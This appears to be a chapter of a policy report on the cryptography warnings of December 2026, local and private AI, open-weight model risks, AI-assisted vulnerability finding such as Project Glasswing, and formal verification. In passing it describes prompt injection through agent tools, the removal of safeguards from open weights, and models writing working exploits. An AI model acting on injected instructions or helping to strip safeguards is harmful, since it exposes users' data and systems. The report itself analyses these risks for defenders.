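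CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten real systems. The group advises people to keep moving to the new standards, choose high security levels and combine methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. Homomorphic encryption may need a separate check, because most practical versions use structured lattices with much larger components than those in NIST's standards.

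### The warnings of December 2026

The lattice papers caused some alarm, but more serious news followed. On December 2, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber policy office jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use." The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry and government to upgrade quickly.

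The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. It described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a significant threat. Eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) backed the government in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which is two sentences long and contains no technical details. A day later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and asked organizations to move to them aggressively, starting with critical systems.

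On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software patch can remove them. The companies added that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. She adds that the findings are separate from the lattice papers, and that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

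Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they have withheld the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The public also does not know what an attack would cost, which matters most to anyone deciding how fast to act.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the NSA's list of methods for operators to look for includes the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the internet but omits RSA and a longer 384-bit curve. A large quantum computer would threaten all of these, so he suspects there is an attack on the shorter curves that runs on ordinary computers.

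A longer curve could well survive such an attack. Suppose a new method reduced the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2^128 steps to 2^64, and a 384-bit curve from 2^192 to 2^96. At a trillion steps a second, breaking the 256-bit curve would take about seven months, and breaking the 384-bit curve would take about 2.5 billion years.

The list alone is weak evidence, because the NSA does not currently approve any of these methods for national security systems and did not say that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But there is other evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, a very common 256-bit curve (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). A weakness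 in 256-bit curves is therefore likely. However, cryptographers use "broken" for any attack faster than expected, even an impractical one, so it remains unclear how practical an attack would be.

| Method | Problem it relies on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factoring large numbers | NSA accepts 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap; a large quantum computer would break it |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Discrete logarithms on a curve | NSA wants them out of national security systems; outsiders suspect a new attack |
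| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Structured lattices | NIST remains confident; the published attack is far too slow to use |

Valsorda suggests the official wording would fit an attack that is already possible but that few organizations can afford. If so, the first people at risk would be those whose messages a rich government particularly wants to read, such as opposition leaders and journalists. Most others would be safe until someone made the attack cheaper.

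### Collect now, decrypt later

The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. In the first example, an eavesdropper would store Alice's 8, Bob's 19 and their scrambled messages. If she learned to solve discrete logarithms ten years later, she could calculate the key and read the messages. Alice can protect her future messages by changing her encryption, but not the ones the eavesdropper has already copied.

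The mathematician Michele Mosca adds the number of years a message must stay secret to the number of years it will take to change the encryption. If the total is greater than the number of years until an attack becomes possible, some messages will become readable while they must still be secret. For example, if an organization needs three years to switch, its messages must stay secret for ten, and an attack becomes possible in eight, then messages sent on the last day before the switch would have to stay secret until year 13 but would be readable from year eight.

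SMBlog suggests that ordinary people have little reason to worry, since the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while hardly anyone will care about an old list of Amazon purchases. That is reasonable for shopping, but a private joke about a ruler could be more dangerous in ten years than it is today if the government becomes harsher, and AI could easily search a huge archive for such jokes.

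Signal added post-quantum encryption in 2023, and Apple's iMessage did so in 2024. Both kept elliptic-curve cryptography alongside it, so an attacker has to break both. Replacing signatures is less urgent in one respect, because forging one in 2036 would not let anybody log in to an account in 2026. But it takes longer, since a system stays vulnerable as long as it accepts the old kind from anyone.

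The US government had planned for a slow change. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order in June gave agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. NIST now intends to publish a faster schedule, but Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems because nobody had time to test it.

Decentralized systems may have the most trouble making repairs. Google can send a new version of its browser to billions of people within weeks, but no company can order a change to Bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to check that a coin's owner has authorized a payment. Bitcoin's users would have to agree on new rules, and owners would then have to move their coins to new addresses. The lack of central control that keeps anyone from shutting Bitcoin down also makes it slow to repair. Nobody has confirmed that the curve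 is affected, but by December 5 Bitcoin's price had fallen more than 25% in four days.

Many zero-knowledge systems use elliptic curves of about the same size. Someone who broke one of these curves could prove false statements, such as that a foreigner is a citizen or a forged coin is real. Proofs built on other mathematics would remain safe, but developers would have to switch to them.

### Whether to withhold the details

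Mowshowitz records that Buterin criticized the official communications on the evening of December 2. Buterin's program gives him good reason to object to the secrecy, because people can't defend themselves if they don't know what is weak. A volunteer who maintains an encryption app has to decide whether to replace its elliptic curve this week or wait until next year, and she can't ask the government for a briefing as Amazon and Apple can.

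Secrecy also favors the NSA over the people whose messages it might want to read. The agency both makes and breaks codes, and it learned of the weaknesses before the public did. Soghoian asks whether it knew about them even earlier, but only people with access to classified information can answer that. He understands that outside experts who have seen the findings had to promise silence and may lose access if they speak, so the public has few independent people to ask.

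The companies have a strong argument for secrecy. If they published a working method now, criminals could use it against every hospital and phone that had not yet changed its encryption. But the companies also warn that labs outside the United States are doing similar research. If a foreign lab finds the same flaws next month, secrecy will have gained very little time, and defenders will have spent that month guessing what the flaws were.

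Naming the affected algorithms would be a sensible compromise. It would show rivals where to look, but the NSA's list has already led many people to the 256-bit curves. The companies could also show how strong their attack is without explaining it, by solving test problems that outsiders chose, each a little larger than the last. The volunteer could then judge for herself how many months she has.

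## Tests of software and AI that people run or check themselves

Cryptography protects data that people send to someone else's machine. People can also keep their data and programs on their own machines, so that no company can read their work, raise the price or close the account. Engineers have built such systems for documents, for AI models and for training new models. Their measurements show roughly how much independence people can have today and what they have to give up for it.

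### Documents without a server

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, and three colleagues from the research lab Ink & Switch coined the term "local-first software" in a 2019 paper and listed seven ideals for it. A program should respond at once, because the data is already on the device. It should work on all of a user's devices, work without a network, and let several people edit together. The documents should still open decades later, stay private by default, and remain under the user's control. Kleppmann and his colleagues rated existing tools against these ideals. Files sent by email did well on control but badly on collaboration, while Google Docs did well on collaboration but badly on privacy.

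Collaborative editing is the hard part for local-first programs. When two people type in Google Docs, Google's servers decide how to combine their changes, but two people working offline have no server to do this. Local-first programs use a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which stores data so that any two copies that have received the same edits are identical, regardless of the order in which the edits arrived.

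Suppose Alice and Bob each have the word CAT on an offline laptop. Alice adds an S to make CATS, and Bob adds an H to make CHAT. If Alice's program recorded her edit as "put S after the third letter," Bob's copy would become CHAST, because his third letter is now A. A CRDT gives every letter a permanent label, such as 1 for C, 2 for A and 3 for T. Alice's edit is then "put S after letter 3," and Bob's is "put H after letter 1." When the laptops reconnect and exchange edits, both show CHATS. If Alice and Bob had typed in the same place, the program could order their letters alphabetically by writer's name, or by almost any other rule that every device applies.

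Because the devices merge the edits themselves, a server that passes edits between them does not need to read the contents, so users can encrypt their edits end to end. But a CRDT cannot prevent conflicts between edits that each make sense on their own. If Alice and Bob both book the only meeting room for noon on Friday while offline, the merged calendar shows both bookings, and either Alice or Bob has to give up the room. Similarly, two offline payments could spend the same coin.

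Kleppmann and his colleagues built three prototypes, including a task board and a drawing program. They enjoyed working offline, and conflicting edits were less of a problem than they had feared, because people who work together tend to avoid changing the same thing at once. But the stored history of edits grew until it slowed the programs down, and laptops on different home networks often could not connect to each other. The team concluded that servers were still useful for connecting devices and keeping backups.

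### Why memory limits AI at home

AI models are much harder to keep at home than documents, mainly because of the memory they need. To produce each token, a computer must read the parameters the model uses, and it can do this quickly only if they are in fast memory close to the processor. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but people who run models at home usually round it to 4 bits, or half a byte, which makes the answers slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 GB and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB, plus memory for the conversation.

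A top gaming graphics card has 32 GB of memory, so the smaller model fits on one card and the larger one needs 16 cards. Memory speed also limits how fast a model can produce text. A card that reads 900 GB a second can go through 13.5 GB about 67 times in that second, which allows roughly 67 tokens a second. Ordinary desktop memory is about ten times slower and would allow six or seven.

The largest open-weight models consist of many specialized parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces how much data must be read for each token but not how much must be stored. Amazon Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. The whole model still has to be in memory because the next token may need different parameters.

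### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and its lag will grow daily until somebody publishes a better open model. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

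Epoch AI used a different index and found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. The difference in ability was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

The result also depends on whether developers have seen the test questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model overall as equal in ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private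 test is probably the better guide. If so, open models are further behind in practice than the public scores suggest.

Most of these models need a server. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming card, then priced under $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model of any size scored three points below the top model on a broad index. The best open model that would run on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best for a single graphics card scored 23 below.

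Home users may be closer to two years than one behind the best closed models. According to the AI Engineer conference's summary of his talk, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on a single 32 GB card would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. If CAISI's comparison is right, people at home would then have roughly what the best closed models offered at the end of 2025. Osman called his forecast conservative, so they may get there sooner.

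### One user's experience

Thomas Hegghammer, an academic who studies jihadist propaganda, has good reasons to keep some of his material off company servers. In 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards with a total of 48 GB of memory. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes the results after two years. The strongest model his cards can run at a good speed has 27 billion parameters and produces more than 50 tokens a second. He thinks it is better than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and could probably do 70% of the tasks he gives to AI agents.

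But he hardly uses it. It takes about 30 seconds to start, and he often can't tell beforehand whether a task is one of the 70%. If he has to check every answer, or redo a failed job with a better model, much of the benefit disappears. He still uses it for long, simple jobs he knows it can do, such as finding broken links in his 3,000 note files.

Hegghammer rents AI services for nearly everything else. TensorX, a European company, runs large open-weight models for him and promises to store nothing. The model he uses most costs $0.26 per task, and Claude Fable costs $7.63. He would need equipment worth £30,000 to £40,000 to run the largest open models himself. He concludes that private AI at home would be mostly for the rich, and that society should build shared private services because they would be cheaper, just as a solar farm produces power more cheaply than panels on separate roofs.

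The 70% is one skilled user's impression, and some others are happier with their home models. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles says earlier models for consumer hardware were of little use for productive work, but thinks the newest ones are excellent value. The comparison with solar power also favors the home model in one way, because the owner of a shared service, or a government, can cut people off from it, while a model on a home computer keeps working without the internet. Even a weak model could be worth keeping as a backup.

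Running a model at home does not make it safe. Buterin describes his own arrangement in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) and warns readers not to copy it and assume that it is secure. He notes that AI moved from chatbots to agents around the start of 2026, and an agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, which gives attackers many places to hide instructions. Hegghammer (2026), in *A reasonably private agentic LLM stack*, points out that weaker models are easier to manipulate this way. Running a small model locally can therefore keep a user's diary from an AI company but still let an attacker obtain it.

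### Private AI on rented machines

The company that runs a rented model can see everything its users send, whoever made the model, so TensorX's customers depend on its promise. A secure enclave lets them check part of that promise. It typically slows a model by a few percent, far less than computing on encrypted data does. The check, called attestation, works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
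2. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded. The program creates a new encryption key.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the new key together.
4. Alice's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program outsiders have inspected. If they match, it encrypts her question so that only this enclave can read it.

If the machine's owner adds a line to the program that saves her questions, the fingerprint changes and her phone sends nothing.

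Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records its servers' software in a public log, and a phone sends requests only to servers whose software is in the log. The servers delete each request after answering it, and the design gives Apple's staff no way to log in and read one. Another company relays the requests, which hides the sender's network address from Apple. An intruder who took over one server out of 10,000 would get about one request in 10,000 and could not target a particular user.

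Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. In 2025 academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could put a small circuit board between its processor and its memory and get past the protection. One team's board cost about $50. Another team used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the secret keys that the chips use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, so breaking into one machine could expose the users of many others.

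The attacks worked on Intel and AMD chips, and both companies replied that their designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. This is a serious limit, because the enclave should keep out the data center's owner, who has full physical access to the servers. Apple uses its own chips, which these teams did not test, and relies partly on photographing components before it seals each server. Enclaves are still useful against hackers, curious employees and a company that might later be tempted to read old requests, but they are much weaker against a determined owner or a government that can order the owner to cooperate.

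### Hardware that people can inspect

Even if nobody tampers with an enclave, its users have to trust the manufacturer, which could have kept copies of the keys. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a company that builds software for Ethereum, asks whether inspecting a chip can show that its keys are trustworthy, and why a user should believe whoever inspected it. Flashbots thinks a verifiable supply chain is feasible.

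Buterin made the wider case for open and verifiable hardware in a September 2025 essay. Computers increasingly handle people's health, money and votes, and he argues that closed devices in these areas will lead to monopoly and abuse. He wants anyone to be able to read a device's design and check that the device itself matches it. One of his examples is a public security camera that raises an alarm about violence but cannot identify passers-by. Members of the public could pick cameras at random and take them apart, perhaps as an exercise for computer science students. He would start with uses where security matters more than speed, since open chips are likely to be slower.

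The engineer Andrew Huang helped design Novena, a laptop made as far as possible from open parts. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* he recalls that no modern computer could start without running several pieces of closed software before the user's own. Critics told him to make his own processor. Huang, who had worked in the chip business, seriously considered it but decided that this too was short-sighted, because a chip designer still has to trust the factory.

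Buterin cites a method Huang proposed in 2023 for checking a chip factory's work. Huang writes in a post in the "Ponderings" category of his blog that an inspection is useful only if people can do it on a finished product. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a suitable camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while it is still attached to the circuit board. The pictures are too coarse to show every transistor in a recent chip, but they can reveal large additions or missing parts.

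Random checks would make mass tampering risky. If a factory altered 5% of its chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. But if a government swapped the chip in a single journalist's phone, random checks would almost certainly miss it, and she would have to inspect her own chip.

### Training across scattered computers

People who have a copy of an open-weight model can run it for as long as their machines last, but they depend on its developer for newer models. They could become more independent by training models together over the internet.

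Communication makes this difficult. Ordinarily, thousands of chips in one building share their corrections to the parameters after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the corrections take up about 20 GB at 2 bytes each. Sending them over a 100-megabit home connection takes almost half an hour, while the calculations in a step may take only seconds.

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a way around this, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then average their changes, and all continue from the result. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and three sites move it to 1.06, 1.03 and 1.00, the average change is 0.03 and all three continue from 1.03. The real method also carries forward part of the previous changes. In tests on models of up to 400 million parameters, eight sites that averaged their changes every 500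 steps did as well as ordinary training.

Later versions compress the exchanges and let sites join or leave during training. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on three continents. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and is one of the largest models that scattered groups have trained from scratch. Anyone with suitable equipment could join the training without permission. Each model learned from about a trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives the first two estimates in the table. The other two come from Epoch AI, which rates its figure for Grok 4 as speculative.

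| Model | Who trained it | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Scattered sites | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Scattered sites | 5 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | One company | 6 × 10^24 | 1% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | One company | 5 × 10^26 | 100% |

Scattered groups used about a thousandth of the computing power behind a leading closed model of 2025, and probably an even smaller share of what the newest ones took. The gap with good open-weight models is much smaller. Kimi K2.5, among the best of these in January 2026, took only about 12 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B. If companies stopped publishing weights, a large cooperative effort might be able to train a similar model within a few years.

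Households could not easily take part in training Covenant-72B. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with half a byte for running a model. At that rate, training Covenant-72B would take more than 1,100 GB. Each contributor needed a machine with about eight data-center chips. The method spreads control from one company to a few dozen owners of expensive equipment, so no single owner can shut the project down, but most citizens are still left out.

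### What stays central

Every method so far depends on chips that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Finished chips are concentrated too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

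A few organizations are therefore likely to keep control of both frontier training and the decision to publish weights. Alibaba and Meta had published the weights of earlier leading models, but in spring 2026 they offered Qwen 3.6 Plus and Muse Spark, respectively, only through their own services, according to Epoch AI's records. Mozilla reports, however, that a major American lab returned to open weights that summer, and that the US government debated a ban on open models and decided against it. Users had little influence on any of these choices. They keep the models they have already downloaded, but a two-year-old model is a weak asset when competitors and governments have new ones. This is a particular problem for the hope that owning AI could replace the leverage citizens get from their labor.

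Published weights also leave much about a model hidden. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included all the training data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Users can run and change such a model but cannot reproduce it, and they would struggle to rule out that its developer had trained it to misbehave in rare situations.

### The dispute over published weights

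Criminals can use published weights too, and the developer cannot take them back. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the owner of a closed model can ban users and keep improving its safeguards, while anyone with the weights can remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model.

GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. It refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a browser component. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

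So many serious software flaws came to light that month that people called it Black October. This also troubled Lambert (2026), a prominent supporter of open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he took it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. He saw some good in reports that security teams were overstretched, because it meant people were repairing the flaws, but he expects the rise in discoveries to take a long time to level off. Closed models find flaws too, so Black October is not by itself evidence against publishing model weights.

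Supporters reply that defenders need these models as much as attackers do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines without revealing their weaknesses to anyone, and no supplier can take it away during an attack. Henry Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

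Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives hospitals some time. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber ability in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's October figure of 6 to 7 months is within the same range. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. This works for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital that takes a year to install a fix will still be exposed when the open model is released.

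Biology is the harder case, because people cannot protect themselves from a new virus by installing an update. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the result shows that the model's safeguards are weak but not how much the model would help someone. If a future model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the benefits of publishing the model would be very unlikely to justify the risk.

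A reasonable compromise would be to publish most models and hold back those with dangerous abilities until defenses are ready. Ordinary users would lose little from a delay of some months. Hegghammer wrote in August that the best open models were more than he needed for most tasks, and he did most of his work with weaker ones. A small company competing with a firm that has the newest closed model would lose more from the delay.

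The compromise would also need rules that cover the companies publishing the strongest open models, most of which are Chinese. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks even if they publish the weights, but only for models they offer in the EU. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models does not appear to cover open ones.

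## Trials of attack and defense in software and disease

Defenders who get the best AI models months before criminals can download similar ones have that long to find flaws in their software, fix them and get users to install the fixes. Several trials since 2025 have measured how much AI speeds up these steps. Defenders against disease face a similar race, but many of their fixes are changes to buildings rather than code.

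### Planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes how teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organizers added 70 flaws to 54 million lines of open-source code, so they knew what there was to find.

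Together, the finalists found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A repair took 45 minutes on average. Elsewhere, DARPA gives rates of 86% and 68%, which match a total of 63 flaws, and compares them with 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier.

DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at $152, but a task could be as small as assessing a bug report, and the average counts a flaw once for each team that found it. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw they found.

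The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The program's maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel. The teams supplied 11 patches for the Java flaws and none for the C ones. The sample is small, but much of the world's most exposed software, including the core of most operating systems, is written in C.

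All finalists had to publish their systems as open source, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. Anyone can therefore use them to check a program for flaws or to look for a way to break into one.

### Project Glasswing

A contest ends when the judges accept a repair, but in practice somebody has to maintain the repaired program. Project Glasswing better shows how this works on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) announced it on April 7, together with its new model Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It instead gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so they could secure their software first.

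Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Outsiders can't see how many of the other flaws the partners found have been fixed, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it.

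More information is public about the free software that Anthropic scans itself. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the first public figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on November 2.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
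| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports came in. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since 3,225 of the reports were sent without an independent check and some will turn out to be mistaken. But the pattern closely resembles Faghani's model, in which AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

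VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a harsher account. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, just 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains the difference. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, although it doesn't show how many users have installed them.

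VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic is credited with discovering. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders repaired the flaws before anyone attacked them.

### Whether finding or fixing is slower

In May, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depended on how quickly they could check, report and patch them. Its own figures support this. By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real. But Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports vetted this way, partly because it lacked the staff to send more.

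The confirmed share of 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms examined and includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Of 1,752 flaws that it had rated high or critical and reviewers had checked by May, 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating.

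Sorting these reports takes maintainers time, and many are volunteers. Some projects asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that billions of devices use, had published their verdicts on 25 of 34 reports by early November, according to VulnCheck. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low in severity. Curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left than most, but its maintainers still had to read all of the reports.

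Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, the company's customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in seven months of Glasswing. The businesses could approve their own changes instead of waiting for a volunteer.

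This suggests that the bottleneck is mostly a shortage of human attention, which money could ease. A company could pay maintainers, or send a tested repair with every report. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI can often write the repair, but someone who understands the program still has to check that it does not break anything else.

After seeing the May figures, Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding too much for outsiders to judge. The figures have since improved, but Anthropic (2026) said in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

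### How much better Mythos was

The early access was most useful if Mythos Preview could do things that other models could not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw separately from turning it into a working attack.

Epoch AI measured the second skill by combining about 15 tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months (plausibly three to 13) ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

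The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws in April was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

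This pattern seems to help attackers more than defenders, because attackers need a working attack and defenders can repair a flaw without one. A model that can demonstrate an attack still helps defenders somewhat, since it can prove that a flaw is real and save them from checking false alarms. But if older models could already find most of these flaws, many defenders could have started earlier with the tools they had.

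### Who gets the tools first

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, described the first group with access as a few major technology companies. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the group in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it set up three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Its public models still block most cybersecurity work.

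Open-source projects can also ask for free scans. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's strongest models will examine any project that joins. A volunteer who maintains an encryption app can have her code checked without being an Anthropic partner, but Anthropic decides what to look for and when.

People without access to Mythos Preview have also benefited from some of the repairs. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker perfectly imitate a bank's website. Other published flaws were in the social network software Mastodon, the LibreOffice office suite, and a popular encryption library's code for ML-DSA, so code for post-quantum cryptography needed checking too.

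Giving everyone Mythos Preview in April would have helped more defenders search for flaws, but defenders were already finding more than they could repair. It would also have given criminals a tool that was best at writing attacks, so selective release was probably the better choice for those months.

The advantage doesn't last long, though. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by six or seven months in cybersecurity. If so, anyone could download something close to Mythos Preview around November, when maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

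### Proving that a program is correct

Defenders could avoid much of this race by writing programs that are free of a given kind of flaw. In formal verification, a programmer writes a precise specification of what the program must do. A computer then checks a proof that the program meets the specification in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries.

Suppose a payment program reads the payer's and receiver's balances and checks that the payer has enough money. It then writes the payer's new balance, followed by the receiver's. Its one-line specification is that *a payment never changes the total amount of money*. Alice has $100, Bob has $80, and she pays him $30. They end up with $70 and $110, and the total is still $180. A tester could try a thousand payments like this and find nothing wrong.

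A proof has to cover every case, including one in which Alice, who has $100, pays herself $30. The program reads her balance twice, writes $70 and then overwrites it with $130, which leaves her with $30 too much. The proof fails in this case, so the programmer finds the flaw and makes the program refuse such payments. The proof then succeeds, because after a payment of x between two different people with balances A and B, the total is (A − x) + (B + x) = A + B.

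But the equation also holds when x is −50. If Alice "pays" Bob minus $50, she ends up with $150 and he has $30. The total is still $180, so the program meets its specification even though it lets Alice take Bob's money. The specification needs a second line, *a payment never lowers anyone's balance except the payer's*, but the computer cannot detect that this line is missing.

This method was long rare because proofs took so much work to write. One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years of work. In a December 2025 post, Martin Kleppmann, one of the computer scientists behind local-first software, calculated that each line of code had required 23 lines of proof and half a day of work.

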